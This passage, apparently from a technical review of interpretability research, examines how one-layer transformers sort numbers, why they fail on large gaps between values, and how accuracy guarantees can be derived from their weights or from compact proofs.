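Qi and Zhong ran the strongest accuracy check on their distinct-number model. They report that the model passed "all possible cases up to reordering", which most likely means they tested one ordering of each of the 3,003 sets. Each set has 3.6 million orderings, so there are 10.9 billion possible inputs.

In this model, the order of the unsorted half can affect a prediction only through the position embeddings. Qi and Zhong found that the attended token's position had minimal effect on the attention scores, so a different ordering probably wouldn't cause errors. But they give no figure for this effect, and for a few sets the right answer may score only slightly higher than a wrong one. Errors are most likely on the set [0, 6, 7, …, 14], which gave the highest loss. Testing many orderings of that set would take little compute.

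Qi and Zhong also give what they call a full proof that the model implements the rule. The proof relies on the two patterns described earlier, the triangular QK matrices and the OV rows that peak on the diagonal.

The argument from the matrices is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't prove that the output is right. The paper describes the preference for smaller numbers as only approximate, and a head that divides its attention between two numbers can output a third even if every OV row peaks on the diagonal. The argument also leaves out the direct path and the separator's row. For the nine sets with a gap of 6, the matrices contradict the rule, and the argument doesn't identify the weights that compensate. The evidence for perfect accuracy therefore comes from the exhaustive run.

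### Large jumps

Testing every input is much harder in McDougall's design, which has 12.8 billion sets. McDougall found that the trained model makes mistakes on lists with large jumps.

Such jumps are very rare in training. A training set of 150,000 lists contains 1.35 million gaps. Of these, about 560 are 26 or more, 37 are 31 or more, and on average fewer than one is 36 or more, although gaps can be as large as 42. Training has therefore hardly adjusted the scores the model relies on for the widest jumps.

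Random testing misses the same lists. A sorter that failed at every gap of 31 or more would still have a 37% chance of passing a test of 4,000 random lists without an error, because only one list in 4,000 contains such a gap. A perfect result on 4,000 lists only shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 0.075%, so the model could still fail on more than nine million sets.

The losses that Urdshals and Urdshals measured in the separate regions of their QK matrices show how the predictions worsen with distance:

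| Part of the QK matrices | Share of steps in training | Average loss | Matching probability for the right number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five regions next to the diagonal | 99.1% | 0.022–0.039 | 96–98% |
| Distant region 2 | 0.25% | 0.58 | 56% |
| Distant region 5 | 0.24% | 0.30 | 74% |
| Distant region 8 | 0.41% | 0.62 | 54% |
| Distant region 4 | none | – | – |

Fewer than 1% of the steps produce about 13% of the total loss, but the model's predictions on these steps aren't necessarily wrong. When the top prediction is wrong, the right number has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least $\ln 2$, or 0.69. An average loss of 0.30 therefore means that at most 43% of the predictions on these steps are wrong, and possibly none are.

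Urdshals and Urdshals describe their model as 100% accurate. This is compatible with the failures McDougall found if they measured accuracy on random lists or rounded the figure. Even if a tenth of the predictions in the distant regions were wrong, 99.9% of all predictions would still be correct.

Region 2 and region 3, its neighbor next to the diagonal, cover the same attended numbers in the same head, so the head copies those numbers through the same OV rows. The average slope of the scores is also the same in both regions. Yet the loss is 0.58 in one and 0.037 in the other, so weaker copying or a flatter ranking can't easily explain the difference. The overall level of the scores is a more likely cause. If the scores have fallen close to those of the tokens that the filter should exclude, the right number no longer stands out from those tokens, however well the head ranks it against other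 large numbers. The other head and the direct path could also contribute.

The pure rule predicts none of this, because a program that always picked the smallest larger number would handle a gap of 40 as well as a gap of 1. The trained scores are fitted to the gaps that are common in training, and they agree with the rule at those gaps, which account for nearly all the predictions. The single-stage models fail at the opposite extreme, on runs of consecutive integers, but the reason is similar, since such lists almost never occur in training.

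### How to get a guarantee from the weights

For a model with one head and no LayerNorm, we can check every list without running the model on each one. We ignore position embeddings for now. Let $c$ be the current number, $y$ the next number and $o$ any other output. The lead of $y$ over $o$ has the same form as the lead of $y$ over $c$ given earlier. It is a difference between two entries of the direct-path table $D$, plus OV differences weighted by attention. The prediction is right exactly when this lead is positive for every $o$.

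The attention weights $a_j$ depend on the whole list, which seems to force a search through all the lists. But every weight has the same denominator, and multiplying by it doesn't change the sign. Since the weights sum to 1, the direct path can also move inside the sum. The condition becomes

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}\,\big(D_{c,y}-D_{c,o}+OV[t_j,y]-OV[t_j,o]\big) > 0.$$

Each term now depends only on one visible token and on $c$, $y$ and $o$, so the worst list is easy to construct. We first fix the current number's place in the sorted list, which determines how many numbers lie below $c$ and how many above $y$. The separator and $y$ each contribute one term, and $c$ contributes two because both of its copies are in view. We then fill the places below $c$ with the numbers whose terms are lowest, counting each twice, and fill the places above $y$ in the same way.

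If the total is positive for this list, it is positive for every list with the same $c$, $y$ and place. Otherwise, the model gets this list wrong.

The invented scores from the worked example show how this finds a failure. The current number is 5, a larger number $k$ scores $-(k-5)$, and every other token scores −10. Suppose attention to a number adds 10 to that number's logit and nothing to any other, and the direct path adds nothing. A next number at a gap of $g$ then contributes $10e^{-g}$ to its lead over the rival output 5, and the two copies of 5 contribute $-20e^{-10}$. Numbers larger than the next one contribute nothing to this comparison.

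The total is positive when $g < 10 - \ln 2$, or about 9.3. So this head outputs the right number at gaps up to 9, and repeats a number it has already written at gaps of 10 or more. Gaps of 10 or more would make up about 12% of all gaps in McDougall's design.

For 51 numbers, there are 1,275 pairs of $c$ and $y$, each with 50 rivals and at most nine places in the list. This requires fewer than 600,000 short sums, plus a few thousand for the separator, instead of going through 12.8 billion sets. Qi and Zhong's distinct-number model would need about 13,000 sums.

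Position embeddings complicate this only slightly. The current number's position follows from its place in the sorted list, so the embedding for that position can be used directly. For every other token, one can use the lowest term it could have at any of its possible positions. No actual list may combine all these lowest terms, so the check might fail a model that makes no errors. But a model that passed would be right for every ordering, which for Qi and Zhong's model would mean all 10.9 billion inputs.

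McDougall's design is harder because it has two heads. Each head's softmax has its own denominator, so the condition no longer splits into one term per token. One can find the worst list for each head separately, but the two lists may differ, in which case adding their effects underestimates the lead. LayerNorm is a smaller obstacle. In a one-layer model, the vectors that enter the heads depend only on a token and its position, so one can normalize them all in advance. The final LayerNorm divides the vector at each position by a single positive number, which can't change the order of the logits unless constant terms interfere.

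This calculation doesn't appear in the published analyses of number sorters, and Daneshmand's guarantee for sorting concerns constructed weights, not learned ones.

### Accuracy proofs for finding the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved performance guarantees for a simpler task than sorting. They trained 151 one-layer, one-head, attention-only models without LayerNorm to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

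These models rank and copy numbers but don't need a filter. The scaled attention score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in value, so each number gets 3.4 times as much attention as the one just below it. The current token has almost no effect on these scores. The strongest pattern in the table, in which scores grow with the attended number, is about 620 times stronger than the next.

Gross and colleagues also tested parts of the completeness claim. Removing the effect of the attended tokens' positions on the scores changed average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%. Entries in the direct path had a typical size of 2.5, while a number's own entry in the OV table exceeded the others in its row by 21.7 on average. No comparable figures exist for the direct path in the number sorters, where the current number is much more useful for predicting the answer.

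Copying was imperfect for numbers below about 7, where the diagonal entry was often not the largest in its row. This hardly affected accuracy because the largest of four random numbers is that small in only about 0.01% of lists. Here too, the learned tables depart from the simple account where doing so rarely increases the training loss.

The proofs differ in how much of this understanding they use:

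| Method of proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
| Check lists with at most three distinct numbers | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ |
| Also treat all much smaller numbers alike | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| Also reduce the QK table to its main pattern | 67.5% | $2^{22}$ |

The method in the second row works because, as in the sorting calculation, the right answer's lead is a weighted average over tokens. If the model is right on every simplified list made from the largest number, the last number and one other number from the original, it is also right on the original. The method is less accurate because it counts an input as an error if the model fails on any of its simplified lists, but it needs about four million times fewer operations.

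The shorter proofs rely more on the explanation and guarantee less. They must assume that whatever the explanation leaves out reduces accuracy as much as possible. The omitted parts are small in the trained models, but their worst-case effects add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified the embedding, query and key matrices separately, the resulting upper limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee worthless.

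The 70% is therefore the accuracy that the explanation guarantees under the most pessimistic assumptions about everything else. It doesn't measure how much of the accuracy comes from attending to large numbers and copying them. A better explanation of the rest would raise the figure without any change to the model.

The shortest proofs would be less useful for a sorter, because its filter has to change at a different place in every row of the QK table and no single pattern can summarize the table. The sums in the previous section avoid this problem by using the whole table, but that also means they don't test whether the simple rule summarizes it well.

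### Replacing the learned tables with ideal ones

A direct way to test the summary is to overwrite the learned QK matrix with a table that follows the rule exactly, leave everything else alone, and measure how much accuracy remains. No one seems to have published such a test on the one-layer number sorters, but two other studies come close.

Huang and colleagues rewrite a transformer as a short program and try to replace its learned tables with simple ones from a fixed library, such as a table that matches each token with itself. They count an input as a match only if the program and the model make the same top prediction at every position used in training.

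Their sorting program passed the 90% threshold, so a short description can reproduce most of that model's behavior on whole lists. However, the method keeps a learned table when no simple one works, so a program that passes may still contain learned tables. A program can also pass while disagreeing with the model on every list of a rare kind, such as the roughly 3% of lists in McDougall's design that contain a gap of 21 or more.

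*Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced RASP, a programming language for describing what transformers compute, and trained a transformer to sort letters while pushing its attention towards the pattern that a RASP program predicted. With a vocabulary of 52 tokens, the model got 99.0% of the output positions right. This shows that a transformer can sort well with attention close to a prescribed pattern. But the rest of the model learned to work with that pattern, so we can infer little from this result about what a sorter relies on when its attention isn't guided during training.

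For a one-layer number sorter, the most informative experiment would replace the QK and OV matrices with ideal ones, separately as well as together. If the learned attention scores cause the failures on large jumps, an ideal QK matrix should fix them even with the learned OV matrix. An ideal OV matrix, in which each number raises only its own logit, should make the model start skipping the middle number in close triples, because it would remove the side effects that McDougall says correct the head's attention. If the model still sorted those triples correctly, that explanation would be wrong.
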